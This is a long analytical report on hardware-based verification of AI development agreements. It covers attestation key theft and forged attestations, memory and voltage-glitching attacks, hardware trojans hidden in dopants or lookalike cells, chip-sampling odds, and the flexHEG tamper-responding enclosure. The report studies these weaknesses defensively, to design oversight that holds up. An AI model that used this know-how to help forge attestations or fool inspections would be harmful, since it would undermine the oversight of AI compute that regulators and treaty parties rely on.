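An attacker who breaks into one machine's memory gets the secrets that pass through that machine, but one who takes its attestation key can impersonate it from then on. The attacker can forge attestations on another computer, so the owner can remove the attack device, close the server and pass an inspection the next day.

A stolen key also undermines old evidence. Suppose production chips sign hashes of the jobs they run, and the verifier later discovers that the developer has extracted some of the keys. Unless the verifier can date the theft, it can no longer rely on any record those keys signed, including records it has already accepted.

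The damage a stolen key can do depends on which keys the verifier accepts. If it accepts any genuine Intel key, the developer can buy one server, take it apart in private and use its key to impersonate machines anywhere. If the verifier keeps a list of approved CPUs and requires each to attest with its own key, a stolen key can impersonate only the CPU it came from. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are now adopting such lists, limited to CPUs in physically secure places. Intel offers a related method, in which the owner of a data centre shows which machines it controls by identifying their certificates. Neither method helps if the verifier suspects the owner of the approved CPUs of cheating.

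Attestation can mislead a user even when nobody has stolen the key. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let the user check a genuine server and then divert the user's data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The underlying problem is that an attestation describes a machine's software but not its location.

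### What updates and revocation can repair

Updates work well against firmware flaws. After Intel fixes one, its TCB Recovery process lets outsiders confirm that a machine has the latest version. A verifier can then refuse to send secrets to any machine that lacks the fix, so a developer gains nothing by keeping the old firmware.

Updates cannot change how a finished CPU encrypts its memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change this, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a fix requires new hardware in the CPU. An integrity setting on newer processors is a partial exception, but Intel recommends it only as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM.

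An update also cannot take back a secret that has already leaked. AMD's chips derive their signing keys from a permanent secret, called a seed, and the firmware version. This is meant to prevent an attacker who breaks old firmware from signing as if the chip had been updated. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the seed from AMD's EPYC Milan server chips using only software. Anyone with a chip's seed can calculate its key for any version, including versions that fix the original flaw, and so make an outdated chip appear fully updated to a verifier.

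The remaining option for a compromised chip is revocation. The manufacturer adds the chip's certificate to a public list, and verifiers stop accepting it. This works only if someone discovers that the key was stolen, and unlike academic researchers, a state that extracted a key would keep quiet about it. Revoking every CPU with the weakness would leave almost nothing to use, since Chuang and colleagues say their findings affect nearly all server TEEs on sale.

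Revocation also conflicts with secrecy. An audit cluster should have no outside connection, because any connection could leak the weights. But Nertney warns that a site without a connection may rely on outdated revocation lists. If someone carries in a new list every week, the site could keep accepting a revoked chip for up to seven days. That delay is probably tolerable for a site that runs occasional tests. However, the list still comes from the manufacturer, and a rival state may not trust the manufacturer to keep it honestly.

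### Guards, cameras and liveness checks

Defenders of current chips can reply that nobody proposes to leave them unguarded. All four memory attacks require someone to put a device into the server, so *TEE Anchor* rates machines in tightly guarded data centres as more resistant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report says that international inspectors could examine chips for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with existing technology. Seals on the server case would leave lasting evidence of tampering that the cameras missed.

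Physical security and updates are much stronger together than either is alone because they cover different dangers. Cameras can't detect a software attack, but the manufacturer can usually fix the flaw it exploits with an update. If someone installs a memory device, which no update can stop, a camera may record them doing it.

Frequent liveness checks can further reduce the opportunity for tampering. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number at short, unpredictable intervals, and the machine has to sign it and reply before a deadline. Installing a device in a memory slot normally requires switching the server off. If the verifier sends a check about every 30 seconds, the machine will miss several replies during even a three-minute visit, and the parties can then inspect the camera footage and the seals before trusting it again.

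These checks suit an audit cluster better than a production cluster, because servers also go down for ordinary reasons. If each server holds eight accelerators and restarts once a month, a production cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce more than 400 interruptions a day to investigate, while an audit cluster of 100 would produce about three a week.

Liveness checks also have to start before the owner has been alone with the machine. An owner that has already extracted the key can answer every check from a computer in the same room, fast enough to meet any deadline. For an audit cluster, the parties can buy new servers and watch them together from delivery, but most production servers have already spent months or years in the developer's possession. An inspector could find a device still in a memory slot, but would find no trace of a key copied last year.

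Gloria Z suggests a stronger challenge, in which the GPU must quickly do a calculation on data that should already be in its memory, such as the weights of the declared model. A GPU secretly running something else could not load the data in time, so the challenge could expose a swapped model or an undeclared workload. It would not show that the questions stayed secret, because an unprotected GPU could do the same calculation just as fast.

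The value of guarding depends on how many machines a cheating developer has to open. Suppose that each act of tampering has a 1% chance of detection. A developer that needs only one key to fake an audit machine will probably get away with it. But if the verifier accepts each key only from its own server, a developer that wants false records from 1,000 servers has to tamper with all of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of detecting at least one act is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. In practice the risks would be correlated, because a trick that fools one camera will probably fool the next. The comparison still suggests that the parties should spend most on guarding the few machines where one stolen key would be enough.

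### Which opponents current chips can withstand

Current chips are secure enough for a company and its regulator when a third party hosts the machine, which is close to the setting the manufacturers had in mind. To cheat, the company would have to corrupt the host's staff or find an unknown software flaw, and it would face legal penalties if caught. The host should keep the firmware current and accept only approved CPUs.

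If the company hosts the machine itself, the chip alone cannot provide the assurance, because the company's engineers could attack the server's memory with parts that cost less than $200. The chip still helps, since the company would have to open a sealed server, install an illicit device and hope that nobody involved reports it. Seals, surprise inspections and whistleblower protection make that too risky for most companies, though perhaps not for one whose most valuable product is about to fail a test.

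Current chips do not withstand a rival state that owns the machine. In its summary, MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and that they were not designed to stop such an attacker from extracting a private key. Researchers with hobbyists' equipment have already extracted one from the CPU, so for that component the warning is now too mild. Gloria Z, who wrote on a MIRI fellowship but does not speak for the institute, calls today's TEEs "unacceptably vulnerable" in a treaty setting, but expects that years of testing and more open designs could fix many of the problems. Both judgements are consistent with the RAND working paper's claim that jointly secured clusters still need to be built.

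A state that only sends inspectors is less able to attack the chips than a state that owns the machine. TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's software as well as access to its memory, and an escorted inspector has neither for long. These attacks therefore mainly threaten the side that does not host the machine. Two rival states could still use current chips at a site where neither is ever alone with them, but they would be relying mainly on the guards for security.

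## Whether either side can check a chip it did not make

Guards, cameras and updates protect a chip from the day the parties start watching it, but not against a change that its maker built in before delivery. Such a hardware trojan could stay inactive for years, then forge a verdict or leak a key when it receives a particular input. No update can remove it, because it is part of the silicon.

Whether either side can check a chip it did not make is a minor worry for a company and its regulator, but it may determine whether the United States and China can share a machine. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose depends on such checks.

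### How a trojan gets into a chip

Engineers write a chip's design in a hardware description language, which resembles computer code. Software then turns the design into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire. An employee, a rigged design tool, or a supplier of purchased circuit blocks could add a trojan at this stage. A trojan in the design ends up in every chip made from it.

Most design companies then send the layout to a foundry, a factory that another firm owns. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the files at the foundry could swap a few components, and the factory would produce the altered chip by its normal procedures. A dishonest foundry could also alter only some of the chips.

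The last opportunity for tampering is packaging. An accelerator's package contains several pieces of silicon, including its memory, and the firm that assembles them could replace one or add another. Such a change is probably the easiest to find, because even a small piece of silicon is far larger than a transistor and may show up on an X-ray.

Testing the finished chip is unlikely to reveal a carefully designed trojan. If the trojan activates only on one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second could need 585 years to hit the right one.

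### The trojan in the dopants

In 2013, Becker and three other researchers built a trojan that required no extra parts. A transistor's behaviour depends on dopants, atoms that manufacturers mix into silicon to control how it conducts electricity. The researchers changed the dopants in a few existing transistors, which altered what the circuit did but left the wiring unchanged. Becker (2013) describes this as changing the design "below the transistor level".

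The researchers tried the method on Intel's design for the random number generator in its Ivy Bridge processors. Chips use such generators to make secret keys, so an attacker who weakens the generator may be able to guess the keys. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, the team claimed that the change would not be detected by detailed optical inspection or by comparison with a "golden chip", a reference chip that everyone accepts as clean.

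Dopant changes can be detected, but finding them takes a lot of work. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, ground down a test chip that worked on the same principle as the trojan and could tell the different dopants apart with an electron microscope. They had to photograph the contact layer, which took up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says such imaging can find the trojan in theory but is extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs.

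Cankaya describes the 2013 trojan as nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy, but the later experiment contradicts this. A dopant trojan is better described as very easy to insert and very laborious to detect.

### Why inspection cannot clear a finished accelerator

An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, with features a few nanometres across. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips. A laboratory can see every layer by grinding or etching the chip away one layer at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues say it either lacks the necessary resolution or needs a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

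The inspection destroys the chip, so the laboratory cannot prove that the next one is identical. It could compare the power use or timing of a working chip with those of a reference, or "golden", chip, but it would first have to obtain one. Becker raises this objection in his slides: "How to get it?" Designers can also add circuits that detect tampering, but a dishonest foundry can alter those circuits too.

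Even good photographs may not show what every part of a chip does. Designers assemble much of a chip from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple function. Dorschel and colleagues looked for cells that do different things but look the same, using published images of chips from four generations of manufacturing (90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, from oldest to newest). For each type of cell, they averaged the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers, over 50 examples to remove noise. They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions.

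The 28 nm library had five pairs of cells with identical patterns, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none, though its most similar pair scored 0.97 out of 1. Most of the lookalike pairs had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

A few swaps of this kind can disable a processor's access controls. The researchers replaced two cells in the design files for a 28 nm version of a small open-source processor. The circuit that decides whether a program may use protected resources then granted every request. They did not manufacture the chip, and a trojan this crude would be detectable as soon as a program tried something forbidden. A trojan that stayed inactive until triggered would need many more swaps, each of which might lead to its detection.

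Dorschel and colleagues conclude that sharper images would not solve the problem, because the cells themselves are similar. They expect the problem to be worse in newer generations. The H100's manufacturing process is several generations newer than 28 nm, although four libraries are too few to show how steep the trend is. Imaging that shows dopants might separate some of the similar cells, but with the drawback that Sugawara and colleagues found.

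All this assumes that the inspector knows what the pictures should show, but Nvidia keeps its layouts secret. Without a layout, an inspector can notice that two chips differ, but is unlikely to recognise a trojan that both contain.

### What random sampling can find

Because inspection destroys the chip, the parties can inspect only a sample and use the rest. Suppose that someone has altered a fraction *f* of the chips and that inspection always finds the change. Inspecting *n* chips chosen at random then finds at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If *f* is 1%, inspecting 300 chips gives a chance of about 95%. If *f* is one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 3%, and reaching 95% would require destroying about 30,000 chips.

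The 1% case roughly matches what a verifier fears from a production cluster, where a developer would need false records from many chips to hide a large training run. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, 1% is 1,000 chips. The parties could expect to catch the scheme by destroying 300 chips, or 0.3% of the hardware, which is expensive but not unreasonable.

One altered chip in the right place may be enough to steal a model's weights by leaking the key to them. An audit cluster is the obvious target, since any chip in it might also be able to falsify the audit's result. A Chinese developer would have the same worry about every American accelerator in its production cluster.

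The audit cluster can be safer than the 3% figure suggests if the attacker cannot steer an altered chip into it. Suppose the parties draw 400 chips at random from a very large stock, destroy 300 in the laboratory and put the other 100 in the audit cluster. If one chip in 10,000 is altered, the audit cluster has only about a 1% chance of containing one. To raise that to an even chance, the attacker would have to alter about 0.7% of the stock, and the laboratory would then have an 87.5% chance of finding an altered chip. Whatever share the attacker alters, the chance of getting an altered chip into the audit cluster without the laboratory finding another is at most about 11%. The parties would have to guard the chips closely after the draw, but they would have to do that anyway.

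These numbers get worse quickly if inspection is imperfect. If the laboratory recognises only one altered chip in ten, the 95% in the first example falls to 26%. If the attacker used cells that the laboratory cannot tell from the originals, the figure falls to zero.

Speed is also a problem. Baker and colleagues suggest grinding many copies of a chip at once, each down to a different layer, so that the laboratory can photograph all the layers at the same time. This would work well for a trojan that every copy shares but badly for one in only a few chips, because the laboratory would see only one layer of each chip. If 1% of the chips contain a trojan that shows in one layer out of 100, destroying 300 chips would find it about 3% of the time.

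Sampling does not help against a trojan in the design, because every chip contains it, including the first one the laboratory destroys. The inspector still has to recognise the trojan among billions of legitimate transistors, with no clean chip for comparison.

### The nuclear precedent

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal how the warhead works. Researchers therefore proposed an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement and displays only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The test machine in the shared test case does the same job for an AI model.

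Nuclear specialists say that the host *certifies* equipment when it is satisfied that the device cannot leak secrets, and that the inspector *authenticates* it when it is satisfied that the device reports accurately. They also treat equipment as belonging to whichever party last had sole control of it, even if it came from an ordinary shop. If a host buys a commercial detector and stores it until the inspectors arrive, it counts as the host's detector. By the same logic, an accelerator that Nvidia sold to a Chinese company last year is now a Chinese device when assessing the risk of tampering, although its design is still American.

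According to Cankaya, three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust failed for anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. Ruling out hidden behaviour, which each side had to do, was a bigger obstacle than building a device that gives the right answer. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

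Governments accepted only modest methods. Under New START, the United States and Russia allowed inspectors only to count neutrons with simple detectors, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Inspectors tested whether a detector responded to a known radiation source, but did little or nothing to check its software for tampering. That was enough for the treaty because little depended on the electronics.

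Some researchers have since tried to avoid electronics where the secret is most exposed. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a proposal by Kemp and colleagues to identify a warhead with a physical version of a cryptographic hash, which "does not rely on electronics or software". An AI test can't avoid electronics entirely, because a large model has to run on chips.

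This history is discouraging, since an information barrier processes one measurement, while an audit cluster may have to run a model with a trillion parameters. It does not prove the task is impossible, because the lack of an accepted method partly reflects what the parties were willing to accept, and an AI treaty might attract far more money than warhead detectors did. But anyone who expects two rival states to agree on an accelerator has to explain why they would succeed with something much more complicated.

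### Backdoor accusations and Chinese accelerators

According to TRT World, China's regulator has already asked Nvidia whether features such as the location check could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could. The report offers no technical evidence for the accusation, and it cites security specialists who say a location check need not compromise the chip or the customer's secrets.

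The specialists may well be right, but Nvidia can't prove its denial to Beijing. Even if it let Chinese engineers read the whole design, they would still have to confirm that the chips in their data centres matched it. The suspicion also doesn't depend on Nvidia being dishonest. The White House and members of both parties in Congress were openly calling for action against chip smuggling while the company developed the feature, and the US government could also demand other functions in secret.

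Distrust of this kind can affect sales before anyone finds a trojan. When President Trump said he would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy them.

An American verifier would be in the same position with Huawei's accelerators. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the chip designers that have implemented confidential computing or announced plans for it, so a Chinese data centre might one day offer attestations from domestic chips. The signature would show that a Huawei key had signed the attestation, but the verifier could not tell whether the chip also had a hidden way to sign whatever its owner wanted.

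Chips from a third country would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but each government would still wonder whether the other had recruited someone at the factory. One person with access to the layout files may be enough to compromise the chips.

### Older and simpler chips

The most practical option is to use older, simpler chips for the few jobs that both sides have to trust, instead of trying to verify accelerators. Researchers at Princeton built a prototype information barrier for warhead inspections around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with a few thousand transistors. Its designers had no reason to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. Inspectors could also image a chip this small in full.

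The results of Dorschel and colleagues are more encouraging for simple chips than their examples of sabotage suggest. Their method found every cell swap that an earlier team had planted in the four sets of chip images to test detection methods, although it raised many false alarms at 65 nm. The researchers also found that designers can prevent unnoticed swaps at 28 nm by avoiding the nine cell types in the five identical-looking pairs. In their test design, this added 0.013% to the chip's area and 0.022% to its power use.

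A laboratory could therefore plausibly check a 28 nm chip for swapped cells if the chip's designers planned for inspection from the start. But the study assumes that the original design is honest and that the attacker only swaps one standard cell for another, and a state might do more than that. Dorschel and colleagues say that no practical defence exists against an attacker with essentially unlimited control over fabrication.

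A 28 nm chip would be a poor choice for running a frontier model. Simple chips are better suited to protecting a cryptographic key, or to checking the data that leaves a machine whose main processors neither side fully trusts. Published open designs for security chips might serve as a starting point.

### Making chips together

Two states could instead supervise production jointly. Inspectors from both would follow the chip from the final layout through the foundry to packaging, and neither state would ever have sole control of it. Baker and colleagues list oversight of manufacturing as an addition or alternative to destroying samples, and rate both as technically ambitious.

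Joint supervision would make it harder to alter a few chips secretly, which is the case that sampling handles worst. But the foundry would have to let foreign inspectors watch processes it treats as trade secrets, and the inspectors would have to understand what they saw. Supervision also would not protect against a trojan that was already in the layout when the foundry received it.

Existing hardened supply chains each serve only one side. Cankaya notes that manufacturers already sell FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, with hardened supply chains for uses such as air-defence communications. Hardening a processor's supply chain enough to satisfy even one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. Joint production by rivals, in which the same factory would have to satisfy both, is still a proposal.

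### Matching chips to a published design

The most complete solution would be for the designer to disclose the design so that both sides can check the chips against it. An inspector would then have to establish that images of the chip match the disclosed layout, that the layout matches the readable design, and that the readable design has no backdoor.

The best evidence is for matching images to a layout, and it comes from work on chips down to 28 nm. Matching the layout to the readable design is harder. Engineers already recover circuits from images to analyse failures and settle patent disputes, but Baker and colleagues list doing this match reliably as an open research problem. Rerunning the design software to see whether it produces the same layout is simpler, but the software may give a different result each time, and a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

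Searching the readable design for a backdoor is a separate task. Experts can try to attack the design, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that a circuit does exactly what its specification says. These proofs take a lot of labour and become much harder as a design grows, so they suit a small security module better than a whole accelerator.

Inspectors could save effort by examining only the part of the accelerator that holds the key and signs attestations. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors would still have to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on this module, because a perfect module is no safeguard if the chip does not use it. Confirming this means tracing connections into the parts the inspectors had hoped to skip.

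Manufacturers would also have to reveal secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest this loss may be smaller than it appears, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading companies' chip designs. Nvidia might reply that a rival with some stolen files is still worse off than one with a complete, verified set.

Cankaya recommends that the field give very low priority to general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. The evidence supports this for accelerators, but the argument for low priority is weaker for a small chip made on an old manufacturing process, with a public design and no lookalike cells. Researchers have shown that parts of the inspection work on such chips, though not yet against a foundry trying to defeat the inspection.

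## The case for stronger hardware security

Rival states may never be able to confirm that a whole accelerator is free of hidden changes, but they have a better chance with a small chip whose design is public. Supporters of stronger hardware security want such a chip, and a protective box around it, to do much of the work that inspectors would otherwise do.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that sits beside each accelerator and does the job of a trusted third party, an inspector who sees everything in a data centre and tells the other side only whether the owner kept the rules. Petrie and colleagues propose a device because they doubt that the major powers could find anyone they would all trust with so much access.

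If the verifier and the developer could both trust the device, the verifier could check signed certificates remotely instead of stationing people in every server hall. The device would also reveal less than an inspector, because it could add up detailed records on the spot and release only a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train". Each accelerator would have its own checker, so the checks could cover a whole production cluster, whereas an audit cluster can only re-run a sample.

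David Dalrymple, who came up with the idea, originally imagined a device so reliable that no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. In their 2025 proposal, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, give up that ambition for early versions. They argue that nobody could justify so much trust in a technology before wide use had tested it. They expect occasional physical inspections, which require a register of the devices. This hardware could therefore realistically reduce the number of inspectors, but not eliminate them.

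Engineers could build the new security into the accelerator or put it around an accelerator that already exists.

### Building security into the accelerator

An improved accelerator would have secure boot and confidential computing that outsiders can review. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, and Caliptra is meant for the large chips used in data centres. With a published design, a Chinese engineer could check that the start-up code rejects unsigned firmware and that no command exports the secret key. zeroRISC has worked on secure boot for OpenTitan that uses signatures meant to withstand quantum computers.

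In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that thoroughly vetted open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and on-chip tamper-proofing still had to be developed and then built into leading AI chips. Petrie and colleagues treat OpenTitan and Caliptra as starting points. They also want companies to publish modules they already have, such as Nvidia's GPU System Processor, which handles communication between the GPU and the CPU's driver.

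*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack on secure boot called voltage glitching. The attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's power supply as the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the timing is right, the altered firmware passes the check. A chip can counter this attack by repeating the check several times and comparing the results.

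A different weakness of a key burned into fuses is that anyone with good enough scanning equipment can read it. A physically unclonable function (PUF) instead derives the key each time the chip needs it, using tiny manufacturing differences such as those between memory cells. Scanning the idle chip therefore doesn't reveal the key. But while in use, the key passes through wires and registers, where an attacker might read it with a laser probe.

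The chip could also disable itself when it detects tampering. Designers could scatter thousands or millions of antifuses across it, which are tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently. The chip would work only while the antifuses had the right pattern of connections, and tampering would set off a pulse that ruins the pattern. Getting around such defences would require equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can alter individual circuits on a chip.

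These measures address weaknesses in keys and start-up code that an owner could exploit, so they would help a regulator and a company that both trust the manufacturer. They help rival states much less. An open root of trust can show which firmware an accelerator loaded, but it cannot show that the billions of other transistors in the accelerator correctly carry out its instructions, so the whole accelerator stays in the trusted computing base. The measures also need the manufacturer's cooperation and apply only to new chips, which take years to replace the old ones.

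### The flexHEG enclosure and its alarm

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, leaves the accelerator unchanged. Its two main parts are a secure enclosure around the accelerator and a simpler computer inside the enclosure, called the guarantee processor, that does the checking.

The enclosure could surround a single chip, a board, a server tray or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they do not have to fit closely around each model of accelerator, but an attacker who opens one gains access to more chips. Heat is a problem at every size. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and an attacker might be able to insert a tool through any air vent. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the vents with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop and passing the heat through the enclosure wall.

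The enclosure could detect a break-in with a fine conductor that runs back and forth through its walls. A circuit would measure the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts or moves the conductor. The enclosure could also send radio signals around its interior and detect changes in their reflections, although tests of one such prototype used only metal probes. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. A battery would keep them running if someone cut the power, and each could raise the alarm independently, so cutting one wire would not disable them all.

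A physical unclonable function (PUF) could provide some tamper protection without a battery. The enclosure would derive its secret key from the electrical properties of the conductor in its walls, so drilling through a wall would destroy the key. But deriving the key may take seconds, which is slower than some attacks, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds.

The device's response to an alarm depends on what it is supposed to guarantee. To protect secrets, it erases its keys and data. It also stops sending its regular "all OK" signal, so the parties know to investigate. If the device also has to stop its owner from ever using the accelerator outside the rules, it must permanently disable the accelerator. Capacitors could send a destructive surge through it, or an electrical pulse could ignite a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.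 Petrie and colleagues would keep the alarm separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the alarm remotely.

### What the guarantee processor does and sees

The guarantee processor holds the device's signing key, a reliable clock and a source of random numbers. It runs checking code the parties have agreed on and signs a certificate if the accelerator's work passes.

In the version Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor controls. The interlock encrypts data leaving the enclosure and can block it. The guarantee processor can combine this traffic with information from several other sources, none of which is sufficient alone.

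| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic through the interlock | How data moves between accelerators | Shows little of the calculation inside each one |
| The accelerator's memory | The model's structure and current state | The accelerator could return false data |
| Instructions sent to the accelerator | Which calculations someone requested | Assumes that the accelerator obeys |
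| Performance counters | How much the accelerator calculated | The accelerator produces the figures itself |
| Power use | The rough type and intensity of the work | Gives little detail |

For existing servers, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network interface controller, the component that connects an accelerator to the wider data-centre network. It already handles the traffic between servers, often encrypts it, and can read the accelerator's memory. NVLink traffic passes directly between GPUs and bypasses the controller, so an enclosure would have to contain all the GPUs that NVLink joins, or the guarantee processors would need to control NVLink's encryption.

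For example, the devices could check a large cluster by counting its training operations, without exposing its work. Each guarantee processor keeps a table of how many operations every accelerator has contributed to its data. When one accelerator sends data to another, the table goes with it, and the receiver keeps the higher of the two counts for each accelerator.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, but the table gives the correct figure of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the table takes only about 30 MB.

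A developer could still cheat by importing a half-trained model disguised as outside data. An auditor could guard against this by confirming where the data came from. Alternatively, the device could accept only data whose hash the developer registered some months earlier, which would slow this cheating but not rule it out. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations by restarting from earlier results.

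### How the rules change

Rules written in 2026 may make little sense for the models of 2028, so the guarantee processor has to accept updates. It installs an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. Those parties might be states, and a major change could require more signatures than an adjustment to one number. An update can also change who may sign later updates.

If the device only provides evidence, its owner can decide whether to install an update, because each certificate states which rules the device was following. If the device has to enforce the latest rules, there must be a way to make its owner install them. One option is to require a licence that expires, for example every three months, with each new licence specifying the oldest version the device may run. Someone could carry the licence in by hand or send it over a one-way link, so the data centre would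 not need an internet connection.

### The test case inside the enclosure

In the shared test case, the guarantee processor would supply the attestation, which would also confirm that the alarm had not gone off. The interlock would decrypt the weights and questions and pass them to the accelerator. The accelerator would only run the model. The guarantee processor would check the weights against the developer's commitment, grade the answers and sign the verdict.

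This arrangement can work with an untrusted accelerator because it limits what a malicious one could do. A trojan might try to send out the weights, but every message has to pass through the interlock, which releases only the verdict. The trojan could still try to leak information through the accelerator's power use, heat or timing, so the parties would have to block or disguise those signals too.

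A trojan could also falsify the model's answers. To catch this, the guarantee processor redoes a random sample of the accelerator's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it fast enough to match one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell chip, so that it could recheck about 0.5% of the work. If a trojan falsified one calculation in each of 1,000 answers, the guarantee processor would have a 99.5% chance of rechecking at least one of the false results. A trojan that needed to change only one number would almost certainly escape detection, which is a good reason not to grade the answers on the accelerator.

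For the recheck, however, the guarantee processor has to read the accelerator's memory to know what to recalculate, and a malicious accelerator could supply a false copy. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to sustain that deception. Until someone answers that question, the design protects the weights from an untrusted accelerator better than it protects the verdict.

If the production cluster also had flexHEG devices, they could help expose a swapped model by signing a hash of the weights used to serve customers.

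### What both sides must still trust

Both sides would still have to trust the guarantee processor, the interlock's encryption circuits, the enclosure, the checking code and the people who install the keys. That is much less to trust than a whole accelerator, and none of it has to reveal Nvidia's trade secrets.

The guarantee processor may not be small enough to inspect easily. A chip with one 192nd of an H100's transistors would have more than 400 million, compared with a few thousand in the 6502 used for the warhead-verification prototype. Petrie and Aarne say a weaker processor might work, but it would recheck less. An interlock also has to keep up with the network, which runs at 800 gigabits per second with current controllers. This speed favours complex modern chips, which are the hardest to inspect. One compromise is to have a simple chip handle the keys and decisions and control faster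 encryption hardware.

The enclosure is harder to verify than the processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) notes that experts can check code and circuit designs after the fact, sometimes with mathematical proof, but that the science of physical defences is much less established. A state that helped design the enclosure might leave it vulnerable to a particular type of laser attack.

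Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rivals design the enclosure together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could build the enclosures for the other side's accelerators. An American maker, for example, would have every reason to keep China from opening the enclosures around Chinese chips. They reject this swap for the guarantee processor, because its maker might hide a way to restrict the other side's chips.

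They would also have both sides oversee production and test about one finished device in 1,000. The tests would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices but, as with accelerators, would almost certainly miss a single altered device.

### What engineers have built so far

The best evidence that a tamper-responding enclosure can work comes from security modules, small computers that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, that hold the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers did break an older IBM module. However, the makers reveal little about how the defences work, and none of these devices has to get rid of as much heat as a rack of accelerators.

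There is much less evidence for flexHEG itself. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which monitors an accelerator's power use at high resolution, but give no results. Power readings are also the least detailed of the data sources a full device would use. Baker and colleagues include flexHEG among the devices that watch chips from outside, and say that many of the technologies they survey have yet to be built or stress-tested. They expect cheaters to be able to get around both built-in and external devices until research makes substantial progress.

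O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, after a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They list protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the open challenges. The case for flexHEG therefore rests on a plausible design and the success of some related technologies, not yet on a public test of the whole system.

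### Repairs

Accelerators may break too often to be sealed permanently. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and 78% of the unexpected ones came from confirmed hardware problems. If about 350 of the interruptions were hardware faults, a sealed tray of eight accelerators would have a fault roughly every ten months, and a rack of 72 about every five weeks. A restart would probably fix some of these faults without a technician opening the box.

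Petrie and Aarne propose including spare accelerators so that the enclosure keeps working after a few have failed. This suits Nvidia's racks, where switches connect every GPU to every other. It is harder with Google's TPUs, which connect in a grid, because one dead chip disrupts the routes around it. The parties could also use small enclosures and replace the whole enclosure when it fails, with both sides watching the destruction of the old one.

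At the same fault rate, an audit cluster of 100 accelerators would have a fault every three or four weeks, which two inspectors could easily supervise. A production cluster of 100,000 would have about 40 a day. Unless most of those faults needed no visit, the hardware would not greatly reduce the number of inspectors needed.

### False alarms

A self-destructing enclosure will sometimes destroy an honest owner's property. Petrie and Aarne say that false alarms should be rare but give no rate. If one enclosure in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, a production cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 100 a year on average, whether each enclosure held one accelerator or 72. False alarms would be less frequent with the larger enclosures, but each would destroy a whole rack. Less sensitive sensors would reduce the losses but make break-ins easier.

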